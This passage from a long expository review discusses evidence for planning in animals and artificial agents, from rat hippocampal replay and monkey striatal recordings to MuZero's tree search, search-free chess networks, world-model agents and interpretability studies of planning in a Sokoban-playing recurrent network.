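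Need then determines the replay's priority. If the rat is about to return to the start, need is about 1 and the priority is 3. If it expects to be there once, 20 steps from now, with a discount rate of 0.9, need is about 0.12 and the priority falls to 0.36.

The rule also explains why replay runs in sequences. When a rat finds an unexpected reward, the step that led there has the highest gain. Replaying that step changes the value of the place where it began, which gives the step leading to that place a high gain, so replay moves backwards along the path. Before a run, there may be few changes in value to pass back, but need is high for the places just ahead. The model also lets the agent extend a replayed path by one step and update every action along it, so the sequence runs forwards. This matches observations on straight tracks, where forward replay occurs mainly before a run and backward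 replay mainly at the end.

On this account, planning at a fork is replay that happens just before the choice. A rat can also replay the start earlier, while it is still eating the disappointing cheese, and then look up the updated values on its next trip, as any Dyna agent does. An experimenter who recorded its brain only at the fork would find no sweep towards the cheese, even though the rat's choice depended on a model. A missing sweep is therefore weak evidence against the use of a model.

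Similarly, Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto reported in a 2014 behavioural study that people seemed to revise some of their earlier choices during rest, before they had to choose again.

In simulated mazes, an agent that followed the priority rule learned faster than one that replayed steps at random. But a brain can't follow the rule literally, because it would have to know the result of a replay before it could work out how much that replay would change its choices. The researchers present the rule as a standard for which memories would be best to replay, and leave open how an animal could approximate it. Most of the findings the rule accounts for were known before the theory was proposed.

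### When replay and choice part ways

In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested the connection between replay and choice with a maze task in which the rewarding places kept changing and rats tended to replay just before choosing. The places the rats replayed had no clear relation to where they went next. The rats more often replayed places where they had found reward before and places they had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps to store memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

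A planner has to consider options that it then rejects, so a replayed path that differs from the rat's next path isn't by itself evidence against planning. In Johnson and Redish's mazes, for example, the sweeps went down both arms. But considering an option should affect the choice on average over many trials, and Gillespie and colleagues did not find this effect. The preference for neglected places is also hard to reconcile with the priority rule, which favours places that the rat will soon visit.

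In an earlier study, published in 2019, Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and Matthijs van der Meer let rats choose between food on one side of a maze and water on the other, and deprived them of food on some days and of water on others. The rats' choices followed their needs, but their replay favored the path to the outcome they wanted less. This makes much more sense if replay helps rats remember a neglected path than if it helps them decide where to go now.

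Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find their way across open ground to a single known goal, while Gillespie and colleagues' rats had to remember which of several places currently gave a reward. Replay might help rats work out a route in the first task and protect memories in the second.

Experiments that disrupt replay have not settled whether it affects a rat's choices. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues detected the bursts as they began in awake rats and cut them short with an electrical pulse. The rats still learned the maze task, but they learned part of it more slowly. This shows that the bursts are useful, and it fits the idea that replay speeds up learning that can also happen without it. But the pulse stopped every burst, whatever path it represented. To show that replaying a particular path affects a choice, an experimenter would have to block replay of one arm of the maze but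 not the other and see whether the rat's preference shifted.

### Orbitofrontal values in learning and choosing

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex change their firing rate with the amount of reward an animal expects, so many researchers have supposed that animals use this area to compare their options. But an agent also uses expected values to learn, by comparing them with the reward it gets. The two uses are hard to separate in most experiments, because the animal learns about the same options that it chooses between.

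In the rat version of the two-step task, a planner learns the values of the outcome ports, where the rat gets its water, but computes the values of the choice ports. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) used this difference to test which values the orbitofrontal cortex represents.

Of 477 recordings of single neurons or small groups of neurons from six rats, 36% showed activity that reflected the value of the outcome port as the rat entered it. Only 7% reflected the difference in value between the two choice ports, which a rat needs in order to choose between them, and 13% reflected the value of the choice port the rat had picked.

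In nine other rats, the researchers silenced the area with light for a few seconds at a time. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less like a planner's. They detected no effect when they silenced it from the end of the drink until the next choice.

To find out what had gone wrong, they impaired a simulated planner in different ways and compared its choices with those of the rats:

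| What the researchers impaired | Effect of the latest outcome on the next choice | Effect of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: use of the choice ports' values when choosing | Weaker | Weaker |
| Simulation: use of the new reward when learning | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Simulation: use of the outcome port's old value when learning | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Rats: orbitofrontal cortex during the outcome | No significant change | Weaker |

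Suppose one outcome port has a value of 0.8 after a run of wins and another has a value of 0.2 after a run of losses. With a step size of 0.5, an unrewarded visit would lower these values to 0.4 and 0.1. If the overall average of 0.5 replaces the old value in the learning process, an unrewarded visit takes either port to 0.25, and a win takes either to 0.75. The latest result still counts in full, but the rat loses what it knew from earlier visits, which is the pattern the silenced rats showed.

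Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. A value signal in the brain, even a strong one, may therefore have no direct part in the choice that follows. This finding is consistent with planning, because a planner also has to learn what each destination is worth. Adding a model-free component also did not improve the fit to the rats' choices.

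The conclusion may not hold for every task or species. In experiments where monkeys or mice chose between drinks of different flavours and amounts, some orbitofrontal neurons reflected the value of each offer, and disturbing the area during a trial disrupted the choice on that trial. Miller and colleagues suggest that the area might help to revise an animal's policy whenever new information arrives. In their task, that happens between the outcome and the next trial, so it looks like learning. It would look like deliberation when an animal sees new offers and has to choose immediately.

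### Single neurons in monkeys

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, made the most detailed comparison so far of planned and model-free values in the primate brain. They recorded 661 neurons in two macaques doing a two-step task close to the human original. The task had the same 70% and 30% transitions, but each second-stage picture gave one of three reward levels, which stayed the same for at least five to nine trials. In simulations, a planner earned about 4.5% more than a model-free learner. The monkeys used both methods but mostly planned.

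Brain activity and learned values both drift slowly over a session, so they can seem connected even when they aren't. To check for this, the researchers compared each neuron's activity with the events of a different session. They found no significant relationships, so drift is unlikely to explain their results.

They recorded from two frontal areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and from two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen. Neurons in all four areas carried information about rewards, transitions and values. The table shows how many matched the value that a planner would give to a first-stage picture, and how many also matched the model-free value:

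| Area | Neurons recorded | Planned value only | Planned and model-free values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 240 | 30% | 18% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 187 | 19% | 4% |
| Caudate | 115 | 23% | 8% |
| Putamen | 119 | 24% | 5% |

Nearly a quarter of the neurons in the putamen, a part of the striatum that earlier work had linked to habits, tracked only the planned value. The results therefore don't fit a simple division in which frontal areas plan and the striatum stores values.

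In the anterior cingulate cortex, the number of neurons that reflected planned values was already significant 280 milliseconds before the two pictures appeared, so the monkeys had some results of planning before they had to choose. But they saw the same two pictures on every trial and could have worked out the values at any time after the previous reward. The early signal therefore fits a Dyna agent as well as it fits an agent that plans just before it acts. Activity that tracks these values also doesn't show whether the monkeys calculated them by representing the screens that each picture leads to.

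After a common transition, activity in the caudate rose more with the value of the picture the monkey had chosen than with the value of the one it had rejected. After a rare transition, this pattern reversed within about 200 milliseconds. A rare transition takes the monkey to the screen that the rejected picture usually leads to, so the reversal depends on knowledge of the transitions.

Neurons in both parts of the striatum also fired more after a large reward, and less if the previous trial had brought a large reward. This resembles a dopamine prediction error. Miranda and colleagues describe it as a sign of model-free learning, but they point out that a planner and a model-free learner make the same correction when the final reward arrives, so the signal could come from either.

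The reviewers, whose comments the journal *eLife* published with the paper, thought the analyses were careful. But one noted that the study contains little evidence that any of this activity causes the monkeys' choices, and that it is unclear how much the anterior cingulate cortex contributes compared with the caudate. Miranda and colleagues agreed that recordings can't establish causes.

Another reviewer questioned a finding that neurons responded to common transitions much as they did to large rewards. A monkey picks the option that it expects to lead somewhere good, and a common transition usually takes it there, so the similarity could result from the design of the task. The researchers accepted that the task builds in this relationship. The similarity remained when they repeated the test accounting for it, but they reworded their claim to refer only to expected reward.

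The monkeys' long training is a more difficult problem. Miranda and colleagues replied that the balance between planning and model-free choice had been stable over weeks of testing, but this doesn't show how the monkeys solved the task when it was new to them. All four areas carried a signal for the combination of the previous trial's choice, transition and reward, strongest in the anterior cingulate cortex. This combination identifies which screen the monkey reached and what it got there. A planner could use that information to decide what to do next, but Akam and colleagues' more sophisticated model-free learner uses it too. Miranda and colleagues accept that they can't yet rule out a learner of this kind.

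## Artificial agents built to plan

Neuroscientists infer a monkey's algorithm from its choices and neural activity, but the designer of an artificial agent knows which computations the program contains. Researchers can also remove one part, such as the search, and measure how much worse the agent performs. For these agents, the question is how much planning and learned values each contribute to performance.

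DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, is the classic model-free agent. It is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network takes in recent frames of an Atari video game and outputs a value for each joystick action, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest value. DQN trains by replaying stored moments of earlier play exactly as they happened. It has no model for predicting what an action would do before taking it.

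AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, uses Monte Carlo tree search to play Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its designers supplied the rules, so its model of each game is exact. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns its own model and so can also play Atari games without being given their rules.

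### One MuZero move

MuZero learns three functions together. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a "prior", which gives the probability that each action is the one to choose.

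MuZero's training only requires the predicted rewards, values and priors to be accurate, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions, such as scenery in the background of a video game.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the position once and then runs a series of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

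score(a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value after taking action a in earlier simulations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s,a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and N is the total across all actions in that state. In searches of this size, c stays close to 1.25.

Suppose MuZero is considering three moves and has run 16 simulations:

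| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The prior is higher for A, but the next simulation takes B because B has a higher average value so far and has had few visits. The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position that no earlier simulation has reached. The dynamics function computes the hidden state there, and the prediction function estimates its value. MuZero passes this value back along the path, adding any rewards predicted on the way, and updates the average value of every action taken.

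If MuZero estimates the new position's value at 0.8, B's average rises to 0.65 and the next simulation takes B again. If the estimate is only 0.2, B's average falls to 0.50 and its score to 0.71, so the next simulation goes back to A.

Suppose that after 800 simulations A has 200 visits, B has 560 and C has 40. During training, MuZero picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, so it plays B 70% of the time. It also uses the visits to correct the prior, which shifts from 70%, 20% and 10% for A, B and C towards 25%, 70% and 5%. When a similar position comes up, the prior will favour B before any search begins.

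The value needs a training target too. In board games, this is the final result. In Atari games, MuZero uses the next n real rewards plus the value ν (nu) that its search gave to the position it then reached:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

This is a value backup in which the later value comes from a search. MuZero trains its predictions for up to five steps ahead in the same way, using the moves it actually played, which is how the dynamics function learns.

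Planning in MuZero depends on learned values and also produces them. The search stops after a limited number of moves and uses a learned value to estimate what comes after. Its results then become the targets for the next round of learning, which improves later searches.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where human testers score 100%. The best earlier agent, a model-free descendant of DQN called R2D2, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games after about half as much play.

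### What the search contributes

MuZero and R2D2 differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a closer comparison on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training, but replaced its training targets with those of Q-learning and used no search. This agent learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that Q-learning's targets are noisier and more biased than the results of a search.

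They also tested fully trained agents with different amounts of search. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In Atari games, it improved only slightly with more search, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. It played well even when it picked moves from the prior alone, without searching, which suggests that the prior had already learned most of what search could add.

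*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured each use of search separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On the paper's scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and the full version of MuZero 100%.

| When MuZero searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
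|---|---|
| Never | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search gives the network better targets to learn from and leads the agent into situations that a weaker player would seldom reach. After training, search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright. The agent behind the 46.7% in the top row still used its model to look one step ahead, so that figure does not measure what model-free learning alone would achieve.

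The searches didn't need to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search depth during training and then measured how good the prior had become. In most tasks the limit made little difference, and a depth of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can take account of rewards much more than two steps away, because the values at its end come from earlier searches that also looked ahead. As in the rat's maze, information about a distant reward can move back a little at a time.

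Search can also make a trained agent worse. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. An agent that did this performed far worse than one that followed the prior without searching. This happened even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model, which made the predicted positions correct, so the learned values must have been at fault. They seem to be unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes.

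People often argue that planning should help in unfamiliar situations. To test this, the researchers trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Pacman and then gave them new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much search hurt performance. Searching with the real game, which showed exactly where each action led, helped more. But the agents still scored far below what they could have reached by training on the new mazes, because they couldn't judge how good the resulting positions were.

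These results come from agents that had trained for a long time on one task, usually a predictable one. Under these conditions, the prior has ample opportunity to learn the results of search, so the experiments probably understate how much planning helps an agent with little training.

### What MuZero's model knows

If MuZero's model were accurate in general, the agent could use it to evaluate any course of action, including ones it had never tried. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model's accuracy on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They used the model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions, then compared the prediction with the actual reward from the environment.

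The predictions were very accurate for one or two steps. The errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent was predicting the results of its usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences it was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training made large errors about the more skilled policy that the same agent followed later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that the policy will perform badly.

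He and colleagues then made the search rely on the model alone by replacing the prior with equal probabilities for every action and the learned values with the results of random simulated play. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model.

MuZero's model is like a map that is accurate along the commuter's usual roads and increasingly wrong away from them. She could use it to compare two familiar routes but not to find a new one. MuZero's prior keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is reliable. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values, and less by revealing better plans.

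This may not apply to every game. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' tests on Go, MuZero's learned model worked in searches about a hundred times longer than those it had trained with, and did as well as AlphaZero's perfect model. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves also meet strong replies to their mistakes, so training favors a model that is accurate about more than one line of play.

### Chess with the search removed

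A network that learns the results of search might play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each an estimated chance of winning. The computation would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

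They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these values. To play, the program uses the network to rate every legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating. The network approximates in one pass the values that Stockfish computed by looking ahead.

The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, many of which require a sequence of accurate moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have solved this many by remembering the answers. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively, and that people tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on. People and programs also rarely play each other, so the two ratings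 may not be on the same scale.

A tournament between programs gives a better idea of what the network lost with the search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, and the network trained on its values | 2299 | 2711 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Search clearly makes each program much stronger. The gap in every row is more than 400 rating points, and a player with a 400-point advantage should take about 91% of the points in a match. The rows are not strictly comparable with one another because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they can see.

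The network's values estimate the chance of winning but not how soon the win will come. Ruoss and colleagues describe a position where one move forces checkmate in three and another forces it in five. Both have a 100% chance of winning, so the values don't favor the faster one, and on the next turn the network may switch to a different winning plan. It sometimes kept switching until it no longer had a win. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network gave each of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning. The network's rating against human players therefore includes a little help from search in positions it was already winning.

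By 2025 and 2026, networks could play chess even better without search, but they had not replaced programs that search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, which still searches, as the strongest chess engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the Leela project that learned from its program's own searches, and reports that it plays at grandmaster level using only its prior move probabilities, without search. In a match for that study, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100. That rating is well below grandmaster level, so the match alone is weak support for the claim.

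These programs play without search in the sense that nothing outside the network tries out moves. The network could still compare possible continuations during its single pass.

### A change in one corner of the world

An agent that plans should pass a revaluation test. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced one for machines, modelled on the experiments with people and animals. The environment has two goals, one worth 4 and the other worth 2, so a trained agent heads for the first from almost anywhere. The researchers then lower the first goal's reward to 1 and let the agent practise only in a small area around that goal, which it can't leave, before returning it to the wider environment. The agent can learn from this practice that the first goal is now worth less, but it has to work out for itself that it should head for the second goal from everywhere else.

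In a small grid, a program that learned a table of transitions and recalculated all its values passed the test immediately. It passed even when the researchers made it learn slowly, so the test doesn't just measure how fast a program learns.

The researchers ran the test on MuZero in a version of Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They scored each agent by how much further training it wasted before it reliably went to the better goal. A perfect planner would score 0. MuZero scored about 2,200 steps with its best settings, and a model-free Sarsa agent with eligibility traces scored 7,300. So MuZero adapted faster than the model-free agent, but it still had to relearn part of its route from experience.

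Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test and gave it to two more agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a model from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions before it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience generated by its model. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm that could reach either of two targets, and neither agent adapted.

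Wan and colleagues identified four ways in which an agent with a model can fail:

| Cause | What goes wrong after the change | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates only the values of states it visits | Values elsewhere still lead to the first goal | A simple planner, and probably MuZero |
| The model predicts several steps at once | Its predictions assume that the agent still follows its old policy | A simple planner with a two-step model |
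| The model keeps training on old experience | It overestimates the first goal's new reward | PlaNet and DreamerV2 |
| The model trains only on recent experience | It forgets the rewards everywhere else | PlaNet and DreamerV2 |

The explanation for MuZero is plausible because MuZero trains its values on positions from games it has played, but Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

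A two-step model has the same weakness as the successor representation. If the rat has always gone left in room A, a model that predicts the food directly from the first turn records that turning left at the start leads to cheese. That prediction becomes wrong when the rat would do better to choose differently in room A.

The problems in the last two rows come from using a neural network as the model. Training a network on one part of the environment also changes its predictions about other parts, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Designers usually prevent it by mixing in old experience, but here the old experience includes the time when the first goal was worth 4. When Wan and colleagues kept this experience, DreamerV2 went on predicting too high a reward at that goal. DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly when they deleted it, but its predictions for the rest of the environment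 became completely wrong. An agent might avoid both problems by deleting only the old records from the area that changed, but it would first have to identify them.

PlaNet doesn't use stored values to judge its plans. It failed while searching with a model that contained the wrong rewards, so its failure isn't evidence that it chose from old action values. Similarly, failing a devaluation test doesn't by itself show that an animal chose from old action values.

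Two of the simple planners did worse than a model-free agent while practising near the first goal. The model-free agent kept going to that goal and collecting its reduced reward of 1. The planners had learned to stop heading for that goal but had not yet learned to head for the other, so they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

The researchers did get one agent, a version of Dyna, to pass in Mountain Car. Its model treats different regions almost separately, so learning about one hardly affects the others. It also replays states from outside the practice area, so the new reward can change values elsewhere. When the researchers replaced its model and values with neural networks, the agent struggled to adapt even with the best settings they found.

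### Practising inside a model

PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2018 to 2020, and learned models have since become much more capable. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings of the game. It substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, using a hundredth of the data.

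Dreamer 4 first learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions. It then practises inside this model and uses the imagined results to improve its policy. This is the same basic idea as Dyna, but with imagined video instead of a table of transitions. Most of the planning happens before the agent starts to play.

In that work, some agents learned only to copy the actions in the recordings. Those that started from what Dreamer 4's model had learned about the game did better than those that started from scratch or from Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model. So learning to predict the game helped even agents that never practised in imagination, much as He and colleagues suspected of MuZero. Dreamer 4 did better than all the copying agents, which suggests that the imagined practice also helped.

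Imagined practice is attractive where real mistakes have serious consequences, but an agent that learns only from recordings can't check its model by acting. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is safe, the agent may practise it many times in imagination before first trying it in the game.

Designers still use models in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length overview, covers both agents that practise in imagined situations and agents that search. It also describes successors to MuZero that handle chance events, complicated sets of actions or recorded data. If a diamond suddenly became worthless, an agent that searches could take that into account in its next choice, while Dreamer 4, like the Dyna rat, would have to practise again first.

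## Planning inside networks trained without a model

MuZero and Dreamer 4 can plan because their designers built them to learn a model and gave them a procedure for using it. A network without either could in principle still learn to plan through model-free training, and the planning would then happen in the network's internal activity as it selects an action.

### A learner inside a learner

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the two-step task with an actor–critic method. At each step, the network received the current screen and its last action and reward. It practised over many episodes in which the chances of winning kept changing, so it couldn't do well by always making the same choice. The researchers then froze its connections and tested it.

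The training algorithm could no longer change the network, but the network's choices still adapted to recent wins and losses because its activity kept a record of them. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. A slow algorithm adjusts the network's connections until its activity carries out a second, faster learning process. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and they may swap places before each session. A trained network can try one machine, keep the result in its activity, and settle on the better machine within a few pulls, without any change to its connections.

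On the two-step task, the network produced the planner's pattern, so a model-free algorithm had trained a system that behaved like a planner.

However, the network had practised the task for far longer than any human participant, so it could have learned one of the fixed rules that Akam and colleagues found can imitate a planner. Its choices alone can't exclude this. To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it, preferably on a task where a fixed rule wouldn't be enough.

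### A network that improves when it waits

The puzzle game Sokoban is a good candidate for testing whether a network trained without a model plans ahead. The player moves through a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. There are also far too many possible levels to memorise.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC on 900,000 of these levels with an actor–critic method. The network has no explicit model or search procedure. Its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board, and the main version runs its three layers three times before each move.

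After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of Sokoban test levels it had never seen. An agent with a built-in module for simulating future moves solved 84%. But a large network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score in Sokoban doesn't show that a network plans.

The better evidence came from a test in which the researchers blocked the trained network's moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept running. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Since the board had not changed during the wait, the improvement must have come from the extra computation. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

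Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They held that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. DRC did all three to some extent. But a network might also improve its answers by applying rules of thumb repeatedly, so these tests leave doubt about what the network computes.

### Reading and editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and these plans influence what it does.

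To look for plans, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activity, on DRC. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activity at one position, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself.

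The researchers scored the probes with a measure called F1, which is 1 if the probe finds every case of an answer without false alarms. They also used the probes to edit the network's plans, in levels with a short route and a long one. They added activity that meant "never" along the short route and activity that pointed the agent or a box towards the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. The table shows the probes' F1 scores, averaged over the five possible answers, and the success rates of the edits:

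| Layer | Probe score for the agent's steps | Probe score for box pushes | Agent took the long route | Box took the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.87 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.93 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.87 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Probes given one square of the board instead of the network's activity scored only 0.23 and 0.25, and those given a block of nine squares scored only about 0.46 and 0.52. So the network's activity contains a lot of information about its future moves that a simple classifier can't get from the nearby squares. Edits using random activity of similar strength succeeded in 28 to 34% of attempts on the agent's route and 4 to 32% on the box's route.

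These results are strong evidence for the first and third criteria. Editing the activity the probes picked up sent the agent down a different route for the rest of the level, which should not have happened if that activity were only a by-product of the network's decisions.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker, because much of it consists of examples. When Bush and colleagues displayed the probes' predictions over time, they saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, the network first planned a direct route that was blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

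A further test measured how much extra time the agent needed to solve specially designed levels. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward at once but blocks the corridor for good. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this delay if the network has to build a route backwards from the far end before the route can affect the first push. The delay is much harder to explain if the network simply recognises blocked corridors.

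The researchers also changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they put a wall across its planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of the five examples they displayed. These examples were selected, so they don't give a reliable success rate, but they show that the network can miss a shortcut, as the Dyna agent did in Sutton and Barto's maze.

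### A plan without a search?

An agent can form a plan without comparing alternatives. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

They trained their own DRC network and found clear evidence of a plan. A probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also edited plans on difficult levels from the standard collection, whereas Bush and colleagues had used levels they designed themselves. An edit changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if at least one of the three other directions worked without immediately trapping the box.

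Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign of a search. They couldn't find activity that represented the value of each candidate plan. Waiting also didn't help the network most on the levels where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan instead of choosing between several by their values. Failing to find something in a network is weak evidence that it isn't there, and they accept that the network could be searching with different rules.

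They also found that the network sometimes walks in a circle before making a push it can't undo, which gives it more time to plan. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Each step reduces the return by 0.1 and finishing a level adds 10, so a four-step circle reduces the return by 0.4. If we ignore the smaller rewards for individual boxes, the circle increases the expected return when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. A model-free algorithm can learn to walk in these circles just by strengthening actions that are followed by higher returns.

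### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. DRC's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. They found that 59 of these, which they call path channels, store parts of a route. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

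To check their labels, the researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because blocking a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

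The connections between channels build the route. When the network first sees a level, it activates a few squares next to each box and target. Small sets of connections, called plan-extension kernels, then spread this activity to neighbouring squares. If a "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. A backward kernel extends the route from the target towards the box. Other kernels let the route turn, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

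Growing a route from both ends saves time. If each pass adds one square at each end, a ten-square route is complete after five passes instead of ten.

Walls produce negative activity. The same kernels spread it back along a route that has hit an obstacle, which erases the last few squares of that route and lets another form. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

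So the network contains part of a model. The kernels encode where a box will be after a push, and the negative activity rules out moves that the walls prevent. The researchers confirmed the main features in four other networks they had trained separately. They also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, which stabilised longer routes and let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

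Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to action values because it spreads positive and negative information along a route and determines which alternative the network chooses. But the activity is not a sum of rewards. Each step in training carried a penalty of 0.1, so an action value would be lower for a longer route, whereas path channel activity does not fall with route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the segments of that route connect first. The researchers could make it take the longer one by interfering with this timing.

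This is planning at the moment of choice, because predicted consequences determine which route the network keeps. The network holds competing routes at least briefly, which answers part of the earlier doubt about search. But it selects between them by the strength of their activity, without separately estimating the reward from each. The planner in the rat's maze instead values each sequence of turns by its total reward.

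It is less clear how far the result generalises. In Sokoban, what happens to a box depends only on nearby squares, and DRC's grid of memory cells suits such local rules unusually well. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a small version of Pacman, but they still consider it an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

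### Looking ahead within one pass

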